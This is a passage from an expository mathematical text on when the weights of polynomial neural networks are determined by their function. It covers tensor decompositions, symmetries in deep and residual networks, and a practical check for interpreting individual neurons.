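$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_l}=\sum_i3a_iw_{il}\,(w_i^\top x)^2 .$$

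Together, the $d$ derivatives form a layer of squared neurons with $d$ outputs, in which neuron $i$ has the readout column $3a_iw_i$. Two such columns are parallel only if the read-in vectors are. If the read-in vectors are linearly independent, trivial symmetries are therefore the only changes of the weights, large or small, that preserve the function. For a higher power $k$, we differentiate $k-2$ times.

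### Networks as sums of powers

A layer with more neurons than inputs has linearly dependent read-in vectors, so neither argument applies directly. Here it helps to collect the coefficients of the function in a symmetric tensor, an array with $k$ indices whose entries don't depend on the order of the indices:

$$T_{j_1\dots j_k}=\sum_{i=1}^ra_i\,w_{ij_1}\cdots w_{ij_k}.$$

For $k=2$ this is the symmetric matrix $S$. Writing a tensor or polynomial as a sum of as few $k$-th powers as possible is called a Waring decomposition. It plays the same role here as the CP decomposition does for squared layers with several outputs.

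The number of independent entries is the number of monomials of degree $k$, $\binom{d+k-1}{k}$. A neuron has $d$ free weights once we set its scale aside. According to Arjevani and colleagues, for $k\ge3$ the function determines generic weights up to trivial symmetries if

$$r<\left\lceil\frac1d\binom{d+k-1}{k}\right\rceil ,$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. With ten inputs, the bound is $220/10=22$ for cubes, so up to 21 cubic neurons are identifiable. For fourth powers it is $715/10=71.5$, rounded up to 72, which allows up to 71 neurons. A one-output layer four times as wide as its input is within the bound from 21 inputs upwards for cubes, and from 7 upwards for fourth powers.

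There are three exceptions:

| Power | Inputs | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 9 |
| 4 | 4 | 8 |
| 6 | 3 | 9 |

In each of these architectures, a generic function has exactly two decompositions if we allow complex weights. Exactly one elliptic normal curve passes through all the read-in directions of the first decomposition, and those of the second lie on the same curve. These architectures are still finitely identifiable, since a real network has at most one alternative.

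The result rests on older work in algebraic geometry. Alexander and Hirschowitz determined the dimension of the set of sums of $r$ powers, which shows that only finitely many decompositions exist below the bound. Ballico proved uniqueness for fourth and higher powers, and Mella proved it for some cubic cases. Chiantini, Ottaviani and Vannieuwenhoven settled the remaining cubic cases in *On generic identifiability of symmetric tensors of subgeneric rank* (2015). Their theorem concerns complex weights, and they extended it to real weights in *Effective criteria for specific identifiability of tensors and forms* (2016).

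In four cases where the parameter count gives the wrong dimension, Arjevani and colleagues raise the bound by one. The raised bound gives the right dimension but is too high to guarantee uniqueness. It would admit 7 cubic neurons on five inputs, and 5, 9 or 14 fourth-power neurons on three, four or five inputs, all of which have continuous families of equivalent weights. For the 7 cubic neurons, a curve $w(t)=M(1,t,t^2,t^3,t^4)^\top$ again passes through all the read-in vectors, up to scale. The cube $(w(t)^\top x)^3$ has degree 12 in $t$, so the cubes along the curve lie in a 13-dimensional space. Seven neurons on the curve have 14 parameters (seven positions and seven readouts), one more than the dimension of that space, so they can slide along the curve without changing the function. The 2015 theorem avoids the problem because it requires $r$ to be less than $\frac1d\binom{d+k-1}{k}$,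 without rounding or correction.

### Above the width bound

If a layer is too wide, equivalent weights form continuous families again. With ten inputs, 30 cubic neurons have 300 free weights besides their scales, but the function has only 220 coefficients. That leaves 80 dimensions of equivalent weights. The table gives this number for generic weights at several widths:

| Neurons on ten inputs | Squares | Cubes | Fourth powers |
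|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 45 | 0 | 0 |
| 21 | 155 | 0 | 0 |
| 30 | 245 | 80 | 0 |
| 72 | 665 | 500 | 5 |

Squared neurons have this freedom even when there are far fewer weights than coefficients, because any two of them can be rotated or boosted. For cubic neurons, the freedom comes entirely from having more weights than coefficients, and it generally involves the whole layer. For example, a layer of 23 cubic neurons on ten inputs has 10 free dimensions, but any 22 of those neurons on their own have none.

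Here is a small case with two inputs, where cubic forms have four coefficients. Two cubic neurons with read-in vectors $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$ and readouts $\tfrac12$ compute $x_1^3+3x_1x_2^2$, and no other pair of cubic neurons does. A third neuron that reads $x_1$ allows them to turn:

$$x_1^3+3x_1x_2^2=\frac{(x_1+tx_2)^3+(x_1-tx_2)^3}{2t^2}+\left(1-\frac1{t^2}\right)x_1^3\qquad(t\ne0).$$

At $t=1$ the third neuron has readout zero. At $t=2$ the other two have input weights $(1,2)$ and $(1,-2)$ and readout $\tfrac18$ each, and the third has readout $\tfrac34$ to compensate.

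At the bound, 22 cubic neurons on ten inputs have 220 free weights for 220 coefficients. The decomposition then cannot vary continuously, but over the complex numbers it is not unique. Galuppi and Mella proved that uniqueness is rare when the numbers of weights and coefficients are equal. Chiantini and colleagues report that it occurs only for odd powers on two inputs, cubes on four inputs and fifth powers on three.

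Cubic neurons can also nearly cancel, like squared neurons after many boosts, although no symmetry is involved:

$$\frac{(x_1+\varepsilon x_2)^3-x_1^3}{3\varepsilon}=x_1^2x_2+\varepsilon\,x_1x_2^2+\frac{\varepsilon^2}3x_2^3 .$$

As $\varepsilon$ shrinks, the function approaches $x_1^2x_2$ while the readouts grow without limit. Two cubic neurons cannot compute $x_1^2x_2$ exactly, so a two-neuron network can keep lowering its error on this target only if its weights keep growing.

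### Checking a particular network

To check particular weights instead of generic ones, we can use the version of Kruskal's condition that Usevich and colleagues prove for any power. For one output, non-zero readouts and read-in vectors of Kruskal rank $\kappa_W\ge2$, the neurons are unique if

$$k\ \ge\ \frac{2r-1}{\kappa_W-1}.$$

If every set of ten read-in vectors is linearly independent, this test confirms uniqueness for up to 14 cubic neurons or 18 fourth-power neurons on ten inputs. With 15 to 21 cubic neurons, uniqueness still holds for generic weights, but the test can't confirm it for a given network.

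An example in Graziani (2026), *Exceptional Singularities in Polynomial Neural Networks*, shows that uniqueness for generic weights can fail for particular weights. With three inputs and eighth powers, the width bound is 15, so a network with 14 neurons is generically unique. But Angelini and Chiantini constructed a function of this kind with two decompositions into 14 eighth powers that share no neurons. Every neuron in both networks is active, and no two read-in vectors in the same network are parallel, so the usual signs of redundancy are absent.

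### The activation z² + z without biases

Activations that mix several powers behave differently because the function separates by degree. A layer with activation $z^2+z$ and no biases computes

$$f(x)=x^\top Sx+m^\top x,\qquad S=\sum_ia_iw_iw_i^\top,\quad m=\sum_ia_iw_i .$$

The quadratic and linear parts both have to stay the same. If all readouts are fixed at 1, a rotation $R$ preserves $S$, but it now also has to preserve the sum of the read-in vectors. If the read-in vectors are linearly independent, this means that $R$ maps $(1,\dots,1)$ to itself. The matrices in $O(r)$ that do so form a copy of $O(r-1)$, the rotations and reflections of the remaining $r-1$ dimensions.

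Two neurons can therefore only swap. Three neurons can turn about the axis $(1,1,1)$. If they start by reading $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$, half a turn gives the read-in vectors

$$\tfrac13(-1,2,2),\qquad\tfrac13(2,-1,2),\qquad\tfrac13(2,2,-1).$$

They still have length 1, are still perpendicular and still add up to $(1,1,1)$, so the function is the same.

With trainable readouts, more of the rotations survive. Suppose that all readouts are positive, and write $a_i=b_i^2$ and $u_i=b_iw_i$. If $U$ is the matrix with rows $u_i$ and $b$ the vector of the $b_i$, then

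$$S=U^\top U,\qquad m=U^\top b .$$

Replacing $U$ by $RU$ and $b$ by $Rb$ preserves both, for any rotation $R$. The new weights are $w_i'=u_i'/b_i'$ and $a_i'=b_i'^2$, which works as long as no $b_i'$ is zero. So the $r(r-1)/2$ dimensions of rotation all remain, and what the linear term removes is the $r$ dimensions of independent rescaling. (Readouts of both signs give the same count, with boosts for some of the rotations.)

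For example, the function $x_1^2+x_2^2+x_1+x_2$ has these two networks:

| | Read-in vectors | Readouts |
|---|---|---|
| Original | $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ | $1$ and $1$ |
| Rotated | $(4,-3)$ and $(\tfrac37,\tfrac47)$ | $\tfrac1{25}$ and $\tfrac{49}{25}$ |

The linear terms of the second network add up to $\tfrac1{25}(4,-3)+\tfrac{49}{25}(\tfrac37,\tfrac47)=(1,1)$, as required. The parameter count is also consistent, since the network has six weights and the function has five coefficients.

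### Biases and completing the square

Hidden biases bring back the purely quadratic case, because

$$z^2+z=\left(z+\tfrac12\right)^2-\tfrac14 .$$

A neuron with activation $z^2+z$ and bias $b_i$ is a squared neuron with bias $b_i+\tfrac12$, apart from a constant that an output bias can absorb. The network therefore has all the rotation and boost symmetries of a squared network, along with one free scale per neuron. Transformations that keep the readouts fixed don't change the constants, so $O(r)$ is a symmetry even without an output bias.

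Applied to the example above, a 45-degree rotation gives

$$x_1^2+x_2^2+x_1+x_2=\tfrac12(x_1-x_2)^2+\tfrac12(x_1+x_2+1)^2-\tfrac12 .$$

In terms of the original activation, both readouts are 1, the read-in vectors are $(0.71,-0.71)$ and $(0.71,0.71)$, and the biases are $-0.5$ and about $0.21$. This rotation isn't possible in the network without biases, because it would set $b_1'$ to zero.

### What lower powers do to rescaling

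In an activation of degree three or more, the highest power usually determines the neurons up to scale, and the lower powers restrict the scales. Each power contributes a separate part of the network's function, which is what a network with the same weights and only that power would compute. The proof in *Learning on a Razor's Edge* uses this separation and is easy to follow for one hidden layer.

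Suppose that the activation contains $z^k$ and a lower power $z^e$. Multiplying one read-in vector by $c$ requires the readout $a/c^k$ for the first power and $a/c^e$ for the second. Both work only if $c^{k-e}=1$:

| Activation | Factors $c$ that one neuron allows, without biases |
|---|---|
| $z^3$ | any except zero |
| $z^3+z$ | $1$ and $-1$ |
| $z^3+z^2$ | only $1$ |

This agrees with Kohn and colleagues' result that two different neurons without biases never compute proportional functions if the activation has no constant term and its two highest coefficients are non-zero.

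In a wide layer, however, several neurons can change scale together. With the activation $z^3+z$ and factors $c_i$, the linear part of the function stays the same if

$$\sum_ia_i\left(1-\frac1{c_i^2}\right)w_i=0 .$$

These are only $d$ equations, one per input. A generic layer of 21 neurons on ten inputs has 21 scale factors and ten equations, so 11 dimensions of joint rescaling remain. With $z^3+z^2$, the corresponding equation involves the squares $(w_i^\top x)^2$, which are linearly independent for 21 generic neurons on ten inputs. Every scale factor must therefore be 1, and only reordering remains.

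Biases weaken the restriction again, since a shift of the input can always remove the second-highest power, as Kohn and colleagues show in one of their proofs. For a cubic activation this leaves only a cube, a linear term and a constant:

$$z^3+z^2=\left(z+\tfrac13\right)^3-\tfrac13\left(z+\tfrac13\right)+\tfrac2{27}.$$

With hidden biases and an output bias, $z^3+z^2$ therefore has the same symmetries as $z^3-\tfrac13z$, including sign flips and joint rescaling. Every cubic activation allows at least the sign flip, because a cubic curve is symmetric about its inflection point. Some also allow each neuron to be rescaled freely. For example, $z^3+3z^2+3z=(z+1)^3-1$ becomes a pure cube once the biases can change. For degree four and above, a generic activation still has two lower powers with consecutive exponents after the shift, so an individual neuron can be neither rescaled freely nor sign-flipped.

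Kohn and colleagues also prove a result that doesn't assume generic weights. For one hidden layer without biases and a generic activation of high enough degree with no constant term, the function determines the weights up to reordering unless a neuron is inactive or two read-in vectors are equal. Parallel read-in vectors of different lengths are allowed. The theorem requires a degree of eight times the square of the width, or 800 for ten neurons, though their summary gives seven times. For the specific activation $(z+1)^m-1$, $m \geq 399$ is enough for ten neurons. *Linear Independence of Polynomial Compositions with Bounded Input Degree* (Chang and Hendi, 2026) extends the result for generic activations to networks of any depth.

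Such high degrees are needed to cover every non-redundant network, but for generic weights a cubic term is enough to rule out rotation. If the cubic term is small, though, rotation changes the output only slightly. With the activation $z^2+0.1z^3$ and two neurons that read $x_1$ and $x_2$, both with readout 1, a 45-degree rotation changes only the cubic part of the output. For standard Gaussian inputs, the mean squared change is about 0.26, compared with an output variance of 4.3. If the cubic coefficient is 0.01, the change is 100 times smaller, and a little noise in the data would be enough to hide which rotation is correct.

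## Deep polynomial networks and skip connections

In a deep network, the outputs of one hidden layer are the inputs of the next. Write $d_0$ for the number of inputs, $d_1,\dots,d_{L-1}$ for the widths of the hidden layers and $d_L$ for the number of outputs. If hidden layer $\ell$ raises its weighted sums to the power $k_\ell$, the network computes

$$f(x)=W_L\,\sigma_{L-1}\big(W_{L-1}\cdots\sigma_1(W_1x)\big),\qquad \sigma_\ell(z)=z^{k_\ell}.$$

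The rows of $W_\ell$ are the read-in vectors of layer $\ell$, and the columns of $W_{\ell+1}$ are its readout columns. The trivial symmetries act on each hidden layer separately, so each hidden neuron has one free scale, for a total of $d_1+\dots+d_{L-1}$. Any other symmetry of two consecutive weight matrices, such as a rotation, is also a symmetry of the whole network, because the two layers together still compute the same function. It is less obvious whether stacking layers creates new symmetries.

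### Testing identifiability by dimension

Multiplying out a polynomial network gives a list of coefficients, each a polynomial in the weights. The neurovariety of an architecture is the smallest set defined by polynomial equations that contains all its coefficient lists. For $r$ hidden neurons with squared activation and one output, it is the set of symmetric matrices of rank at most $r$.

The dimension of the neurovariety equals the rank, at generic weights, of the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the coefficients with respect to the weights. The remaining directions in weight space lie along the fiber. Usevich and colleagues show that a network of pure powers is finitely identifiable exactly when this rank equals the number of weights minus the number of hidden neurons. Since the rank can only drop at special weights, finding a single weight setting with this rank is enough to prove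 finite identifiability for generic weights.

Massarenti and Mella (2025), in *The Alexander-Hirschowitz Theorem for Neurovarieties*, work through a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of two cubic neurons each, and one output. It has $4+4+2=10$ weights and four hidden neurons, so the rank should be 6. The output has degree 9 in two variables and therefore ten coefficients. To check the rank, let the first layer read $x_1$ and $x_2$, so that the network computes

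$$a_1(x_1^3+b_1x_2^3)^3+a_2(x_1^3+b_2x_2^3)^3 .$$

The expression contains only the monomials $x_1^9$, $x_1^6x_2^3$, $x_1^3x_2^6$ and $x_2^9$. Turning the first neuron's weight vector slightly towards $x_2$ adds $x_1^8x_2$, $x_1^5x_2^4$ and $x_1^2x_2^7$. Turning the second neuron's weight vector slightly towards $x_1$ adds $x_1^7x_2^2$, $x_1^4x_2^5$ and $x_1x_2^8$. The four parameters $a_i$ and $b_i$ change the original four coefficients independently, because the expression is an ordinary cubic network in $x_1^3$ and $x_2^3$. The rank is therefore $1+1+4=6$, as required.

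With squares instead of cubes, the same architecture has a continuous symmetry beyond scaling. Its output has degree 4 and only five coefficients, so the fiber has at least five dimensions. Four of them are scalings, and the fifth is a rotation or boost of the second hidden layer.

### From two layers to many

Usevich and colleagues reduce the deep case to networks with one hidden layer. Each hidden layer $\ell$ of the deep network corresponds to a small network with $d_\ell$ hidden neurons of power $k_\ell$, $d_{\ell+1}$ outputs, and as many inputs as the narrowest layer before layer $\ell$, counting the input layer. Their localization theorem states that if all these small networks are finitely identifiable, so is the deep one.

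The proof adds one layer at a time. Let $q(x)$ be the vector of weighted sums that enter the last activation, so that the output is $W_L\,\sigma_{L-1}(q(x))$. If the layers producing $q$ are already finitely identifiable, it is enough to show that small changes in $q$ and $W_L$ preserve the output only if they are rescalings. This is again a statement about the rank of a Jacobian, so it is enough to check one choice of weights. Usevich and colleagues choose earlier weights that make $q$ especially simple. In the cubic example, making each first-layer neuron depend on a single input similarly turned the remaining layers into a one-hidden-layer network in $x_1^3$ and $x_2^3$. The theorem depends on the width of the narrowest layer because that width limits how many such variables can pass through.

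Combined with Kruskal's condition for one hidden layer, the theorem gives simple rules for networks whose input and hidden layers all have width at least 2:

| Widths | Powers that guarantee finite identifiability |
|---|---|
| never increasing, at least two outputs | 2 or more in every layer |
| never increasing up to the last hidden layer, one output | 3 or more in the last hidden layer, 2 or more elsewhere |
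| narrowing to width $b$, then widening | 2 or more, and at least $d/(b-1)$ in each later hidden layer of width $d$ |
| any | at least $2d-1$ in a hidden layer of width $d$ |

In a network with a single output, the last hidden layer needs activations of degree 3, because squared activations there allow the same rotations and boosts as in a network with one hidden layer, regardless of depth. Squared activations in earlier layers don't allow these symmetries, because they feed into several neurons in the next layer with generic weights, and those neurons' weighted sums act as multiple outputs.

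With biases, the squaring activation is still enough for networks with non-increasing widths and at least two outputs, and the general threshold becomes $2d+1$.

The threshold $2d-1$ covers the worst case, a layer with one output behind a bottleneck of width 2. Earlier thresholds grew with the square of the width. Massarenti and Mella show that linear growth is unavoidable in general. In a network with two inputs, a first hidden layer of $s$ neurons of degree $k$, a second hidden layer of two neurons, and one output, the second layer's weighted sums are two polynomials of degree $k$ in two variables, with $2(k+1)$ coefficients altogether. The weights that produce them have $2s+2s-s=3s$ free dimensions after subtracting one scale for each first-layer neuron. If $k<(3s-2)/2$, there are more free weights than coefficients, so continuous families of equivalent weights remain.

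With $s=3$ and cubes in both layers, there are nine free weights but only eight coefficients. Counting over the whole network would not reveal this extra dimension, because the final output has degree 9 and ten coefficients, more than the network's nine free weights. Fourth powers in the first layer remove the extra dimension, even though the general threshold is fifth powers.

### Two networks with the same function

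Full rank rules out continuous families, but it can't detect a separate weight setting far away. Usevich and colleagues give an example with two inputs, two hidden layers of two squared neurons, and two outputs:

$$f(x)=\big((x_1^2+x_2^2)^2,\ (x_1^2-x_2^2)^2\big).$$

Two networks compute this function. In the table, $A$ and $B$ are the weighted sums that enter the second hidden layer.

| | First network | Second network |
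|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer | $x_1^2$ and $x_2^2$ | $(x_1+x_2)^2$ and $(x_1-x_2)^2$ |
| $A$ | $x_1^2+x_2^2$ | $x_1^2+x_2^2$ |
| $B$ | $x_1^2-x_2^2$ | $2x_1x_2$ |
| Outputs | $A^2$ and $B^2$ | $A^2$ and $A^2-B^2$ |

The second network computes the same function as the first because $(x_1^2+x_2^2)^2-(2x_1x_2)^2=(x_1^2-x_2^2)^2$. Its first-layer weight vectors lie along the diagonals instead of the axes, so no reordering or rescaling of neurons turns one network into the other.

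Yet in both networks, each pair of consecutive layers is unique when we treat its inputs as independent variables. With $u=x_1^2$ and $v=x_2^2$, the two outputs differ by $(u+v)^2-(u-v)^2=4uv$. This equals $(2x_1x_2)^2$ once we substitute the first layer's activations, although it is not the square of any combination of $u$ and $v$. Checking each pair of layers separately therefore cannot prove that a trained network's weights are unique.

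The coincidence is rare, though. Suppose that all weight matrices are invertible and that the second layer computes $A=\alpha u+\beta v$ and $B=\gamma u+\delta v$, where $u$ and $v$ are the squares from the first layer. For another weighted sum to replace $A$ or $B$, its square has to be a combination of $A^2$ and $B^2$. Factoring that combination shows that it must be a multiple of $uv$, and such a multiple exists only if

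$$\alpha\delta+\beta\gamma=0 .$$

The first network has $\alpha=\beta=\gamma=1$ and $\delta=-1$, which satisfies the equation. Generic weights don't satisfy it, so this small architecture is globally identifiable despite the exception. Usevich and colleagues conjecture that every architecture meeting the conditions of their localization theorem is also globally identifiable, though the theorem proves only finite identifiability.

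### Uniqueness with high powers

Such coincidences cannot occur when the power is high enough. By a theorem of Newman and Slater, which Kohn and colleagues quote, the $k$-th powers of $m$ non-zero polynomials are linearly independent if no two of the polynomials are proportional and $k>m(m-2)$. *Linear independence of powers for polynomials* (2025) proves a result of this type by bounding the number of distinct roots. The squares of $x_1^2+x_2^2$, $x_1^2-x_2^2$ and $2x_1x_2$ are linearly dependent, which is consistent with the theorem because $k=2$ is less than $m(m-2)=3$.

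We can apply the theorem to a network one layer at a time, starting from the top. If two networks with $n$ neurons in their last hidden layer compute the same function, subtracting one from the other gives a linear relation among $2n$ powers. When the exponent $k$ is greater than $4n(n-1)$, which is 360 for ten neurons, this relation implies that every weighted sum in one network is proportional to a weighted sum in the other, provided that no neuron is redundant or inactive. The same argument then applies to the layer below.

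Massarenti and Mella lower the requirement to $k\ge2d-1$, or 19 for ten neurons, for generic weights and at least two outputs. One output leaves finitely many possibilities for the space spanned by the last hidden layer's activations, and a second output leaves only one. They then recover the neurons from this space using the linear independence of up to $2d$ different $k$-th powers of linear forms. In deeper layers, however, the activations are powers of polynomials rather than of linear forms, and these can be linearly dependent. For example, over the complex numbers, the fifth powers of four quadratic polynomials can add up to zero even when no two are proportional. This step therefore seems to need a further argument when $k$ is below Newman and Slater's bound.

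*Learning on a Razor's Edge* proves finite identifiability at any depth if the activation is a generic polynomial of sufficiently high degree and every layer before the output has width at least 2. The dimension of the neurovariety then equals the number of weights, because the polynomial's lower powers remove the free scales. The explicit degree bound is about $4\times10^{16}$ for two hidden layers of ten neurons, though the paper calls the bound extremely loose.

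Chang and Hendi require only degree $10D^2-9D+4$, where $D$ is the largest width before the output. For $D=10$, this is 914 at any depth. They also reach a stronger conclusion. Without biases, the weights are unique up to reordering unless a neuron is inactive or duplicated, which are the same exceptions as with one hidden layer.

Theorems about generic weights don't automatically apply to architectures that share weights, because shared weights form a set of measure zero. Convolutional layers, which apply the same weights at every position, are the main example. Hendi, Persson and Larfors (2026) study these layers for any finite group of symmetries that the layers respect, in *The Geometry of Polynomial Group Convolutional Neural Networks*. They find that with power activations of degree 2 or more, the weights are globally identifiable at any depth, up to rescaling and the action of the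 group.

### What a skip connection fixes

A skip connection adds a layer's input to its output. Dahlgren, Marchetti and Kohn (2026), in *Polynomial Residual Networks Are Generically Identifiable*, study networks made of $L$ such layers, all of width $d$:

$$f_0(x)=x,\qquad f_\ell(x)=f_{\ell-1}(x)+\sigma\big(W_\ell f_{\ell-1}(x)+b_\ell\big).$$

Neuron $i$ of each layer adds its activation to coordinate $i$ of the running vector. Reordering the neurons is no longer a symmetry, because it would send their activations to the wrong coordinates. Continuous rescaling is no longer a symmetry either, because there is no readout weight to compensate. If the activation is $z^k$, multiplying a neuron's weights by $c$ multiplies its activation by $c^k$, which must equal 1. For odd $k$ this allows only $c=1$, and for even $k$ it also allows $c=-1$.

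Dahlgren and colleagues prove that nothing else remains for generic weights:

| Activation | Biases | Weight settings with the same function |
|---|---|---|
| generic polynomial of degree 5 or more | with or without | 1 |
| $z^k$, $k$ odd, $k\ge3$ | with or without | 1 |
| $z^k$, $k$ even, $k\ge4$ | with or without | $2^{Ld}$ |
| $z^2$ | without | $2^{Ld}$ |

The number $2^{Ld}$ arises because the sign of each of the $Ld$ neurons can be chosen independently. The same pattern holds in networks without biases for other activations that have no constant or linear term. The signs are free if all exponents are even, as in $z^4+z^2$, and the weights are unique if any exponent is odd. The required degrees do not depend on width or depth, unlike the known bounds for plain networks.

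The smallest deep case has one coordinate, two layers, squares and no biases. With weights $a$ and $b$, it computes

$$f_2(x)=x+(a^2+b^2)\,x^2+2a^2b^2\,x^3+a^4b^2\,x^4 .$$

If $a$ and $b$ are both nonzero, dividing the last coefficient by the one before it gives $a^2/2$, which then determines $b^2$. The coefficients don't determine the signs of $a$ and $b$, so $2^2=4$ weight settings are possible.

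The general proof compares degrees. Suppose that two networks with activation $z^k$ have the same output. In one coordinate of the last layer, let $p$ and $\tilde p$ be the two networks' weighted sums and $u$ and $\tilde u$ the values that skip the layer. Then

$$p^k-\tilde p^k=\tilde u-u .$$

For generic weights, $p$ has degree $R=k^{L-1}$, and the right side has degree at most $R$. The terms of highest degree on the left must cancel, so $\tilde p$ has the same leading part as $\omega p$ for some $\omega$ with $\omega^k=1$. If $\tilde p$ and $\omega p$ differed by a non-zero polynomial $q$ of lower degree, the left side would have degree $\deg q+(k-1)R$. For $k\ge3$ this is at least $2R$, which exceeds the right side's maximum degree of $R$. Therefore $\tilde p=\omega p$ and $\tilde u=u$.

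So the last layer's weights agree up to sign and the functions below it agree exactly, which lets us remove the layer and repeat the argument. For squares, the degree on the left would be $\deg q+R$, which still exceeds $R$ unless $q$ is a constant. The argument works without biases because $q$ then has no constant term, but it fails for squares with biases, and the theorem leaves out this case.

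For a generic polynomial, the proof first shifts the input to remove the second-highest power. If the degree is at least 5, a quadratic and a cubic term generally remain after the shift, and together they rule out sign flips.

### Rotation between layers

Rotation symmetry can return at special weights, even between neurons in different layers. Dahlgren and colleagues give a width-2 example with square activations, in which one neuron in each layer reads only $x_1$ and adds to the second coordinate. The function depends on the two neurons' weights, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, only through $\alpha^2+\beta^2$, so moving $(\alpha,\beta)$ around a circle centered at the origin leaves it unchanged.

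With three coordinates, the read-in vectors can turn as well. Suppose that the first layer changes only coordinate 3, and that in both layers the neuron writing to this coordinate reads only coordinates 1 and 2. With read-in vectors $w$ and $v$, the third output is

$$x_3+(w^\top x)^2+(v^\top x)^2 ,$$

and any rotation of $w$ and $v$ into each other preserves it. The two neurons behave like neighbors in a single layer, because the second one reads coordinates that the first layer left unchanged. This requires rows of zeros in the first layer's weight matrix, which generic weights don't have.

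### Transformer blocks have a readout matrix

The uniqueness theorem requires constant width, a skip connection around each activation and no separate readout matrix. Dahlgren and colleagues leave networks of unequal widths to future work. A feed-forward layer in a transformer also has a skip connection, but it computes

$$f_\ell=f_{\ell-1}+P_\ell\,\sigma(W_\ell f_{\ell-1}),$$

usually with more hidden neurons than coordinates. The readout matrix $P_\ell$ brings back the trivial symmetries and, if the activation is a plain square, the rotations and boosts of neurons with parallel readout columns.

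In a transformer, the skip connection instead restricts changes of basis between layers. Without it, one could insert a different invertible matrix after each $P_\ell$ and undo it in $W_{\ell+1}$. But the skip connection carries the same running vector through all layers, so a change of basis generally has to be the same everywhere. The embedding and output matrices can absorb one such change, except where normalization layers restrict it.

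The skip connection may even add approximate symmetries. If each layer changes the running vector only slightly, later layers read nearly the same vector as earlier ones, and the layers' contributions add up almost as they would in one wide layer. Rotating squared neurons in different layers into each other then nearly preserves the network's output if their readout columns are parallel.

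## What can be read off the weights, case by case

How much we can learn about the function from a neuron's weights depends on the activation, the number of outputs and the width of the layer. The table lists the main cases, assuming the layer has no spare neurons and the weights are otherwise generic. In the table, "line" means a direction up to sign.

| Layer | What can change besides order | What is safe to read |
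|---|---|---|
| Squares, one output | rotations, boosts, scale | the span of the read-in vectors, the number of neurons of each sign, the interaction matrix |
| Squares, several outputs, no parallel readout columns | scale | each neuron's line, and its readout column times $\lvert w\rvert^2$ |
| Squares, some parallel columns | rotations and boosts within each parallel group, scale | each group's span and interaction matrix |
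| Bilinear, one output | a larger mixing group, two scales per neuron | the interaction matrix |
| Bilinear, several outputs, no parallel columns, at most half as many neurons as inputs | two scales per neuron, swaps of $w$ and $v$ | the two lines of each neuron, but not which is $w$ |
| Squared ReLU | positive scale | each neuron's direction including its sign, and its strength |
| $z^k$ with $k\ge3$ | scale | each neuron's line, and the size of $a\lvert w\rvert^k$ |
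| $z^3+z^2$ without biases | nothing | direction, sign and length |
| $z^2+z$ with biases | as for squares | as for squares |
| Any polynomial layer above its width limit | families that involve many neurons at once | the coefficients of the function |

Trained weights can be exceptions to these rules, and not only in networks with quadratic activations. *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (2026) cites complete descriptions of the symmetries of ReLU networks with one hidden layer, which include redundancies beyond reordering and rescaling. Because of such exceptions, each layer has to be checked individually.

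### A procedure for one layer

For a layer of squared neurons, the check has five steps.

1. Delete neurons with a zero readout column or a zero read-in vector, and merge neurons whose read-in vectors lie on the same line.
2. Rescale every read-in vector to length 1 and multiply its readout column by the square of the old length.
3. Group the neurons whose readout columns are parallel.
4. Compute the Jacobian of the function's coefficients with respect to the weights. The number of weights minus its rank is the number of flat directions. If the read-in vectors are linearly independent, expect one flat direction for each neuron's scale and one for each pair of neurons within a group.
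5. If the count matches, read the neurons that are alone in their group, and read only the interaction matrix of each larger group. If there are more flat directions than expected, the layer has some other freedom, for example because it is too wide.

Bilinear layers need two scales per neuron in step 4. A group of $m$ bilinear neurons adds $2m(m-1)$ flat directions if all its read-in vectors are linearly independent. Squared ReLU has no finite list of coefficients, so its Jacobian must contain the derivatives of the outputs on a large set of inputs.

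The count in step 4 is local, so a match doesn't rule out a separate solution elsewhere. A surplus also needs checking, because the function may stay constant along a direction only to first order.

### Two settings with the same function

Here are two weight settings for a layer with three inputs, three squared neurons and two outputs. The last two columns show the result of step 2.

| Setting | Read-in vector | Readout column | Rescaled read-in vector | Rescaled readout column |
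|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $(5,0,0)$ | $(1,2)$ | $(1,0,0)$ | $(25,50)$ |
| A | $(0,10,0)$ | $(1,2)$ | $(0,1,0)$ | $(100,200)$ |
| A | $(1,1,1)$ | $(4,-4)$ | $(0.58,0.58,0.58)$ | $(12,-12)$ |
| B | $(2,2,2)$ | $(1,-1)$ | $(0.58,0.58,0.58)$ | $(12,-12)$ |
| B | $(3,8,0)$ | $(1,2)$ | $(0.35,0.94,0)$ | $(73,146)$ |
| B | $(2,-3,0)$ | $(4,8)$ | $(0.55,-0.83,0)$ | $(52,104)$ |

After rescaling, the neuron that reads $(1,1,1)$ is identical in both settings. The other two neurons still look different. In A they read one input each, while in B both mix $x_1$ and $x_2$. But in both settings their readout columns are parallel to $(1,2)$, so they form a group, and the groups compute the same quadratic form:

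$$(5x_1)^2+(10x_2)^2=(3x_1+8x_2)^2+4(2x_1-3x_2)^2=25x_1^2+100x_2^2 .$$

The first output receives this form once and the second receives it twice.

The only flat directions are the three scales and one rotation of the parallel pair. The layer has 15 weights, and its two quadratic forms have 12 coefficients. By the criterion of Usevich and colleagues, the Jacobian has rank $15-3=12$ at generic weights. In both settings its rank is 11, which leaves $15-11=4$ flat directions.

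So the neuron on $(1,1,1)$ can be read safely off the weights. For the other two neurons, only the $x_1x_2$-plane and the form $25x_1^2+100x_2^2$ can. The form's eigenvectors are A's read-in vectors, and weight decay on both layers would favor that arrangement, but the function alone gives no reason to prefer A to B.

Readout columns in trained layers are rarely exactly parallel, so the Jacobian's singular values are more useful than its rank. When two columns are nearly parallel, rotating the corresponding pair of neurons gives a small singular value instead of a zero, so a little noise could rotate the recovered neurons by a large angle.

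### Does symmetry justify reading neurons?

Godfrey and colleagues suggested in 2022 that symmetry could justify the common practice of interpreting individual ReLU neurons. The space of hidden activations has one axis per neuron. ReLU's intertwiner group contains only permutations and positive rescalings, so it maps the set of positive half-axes to itself. Godfrey and colleagues prove that if the group maps a finite set of rays to itself, every ray in the set lies along a neuron's axis. The group therefore singles out only the neurons' axes.

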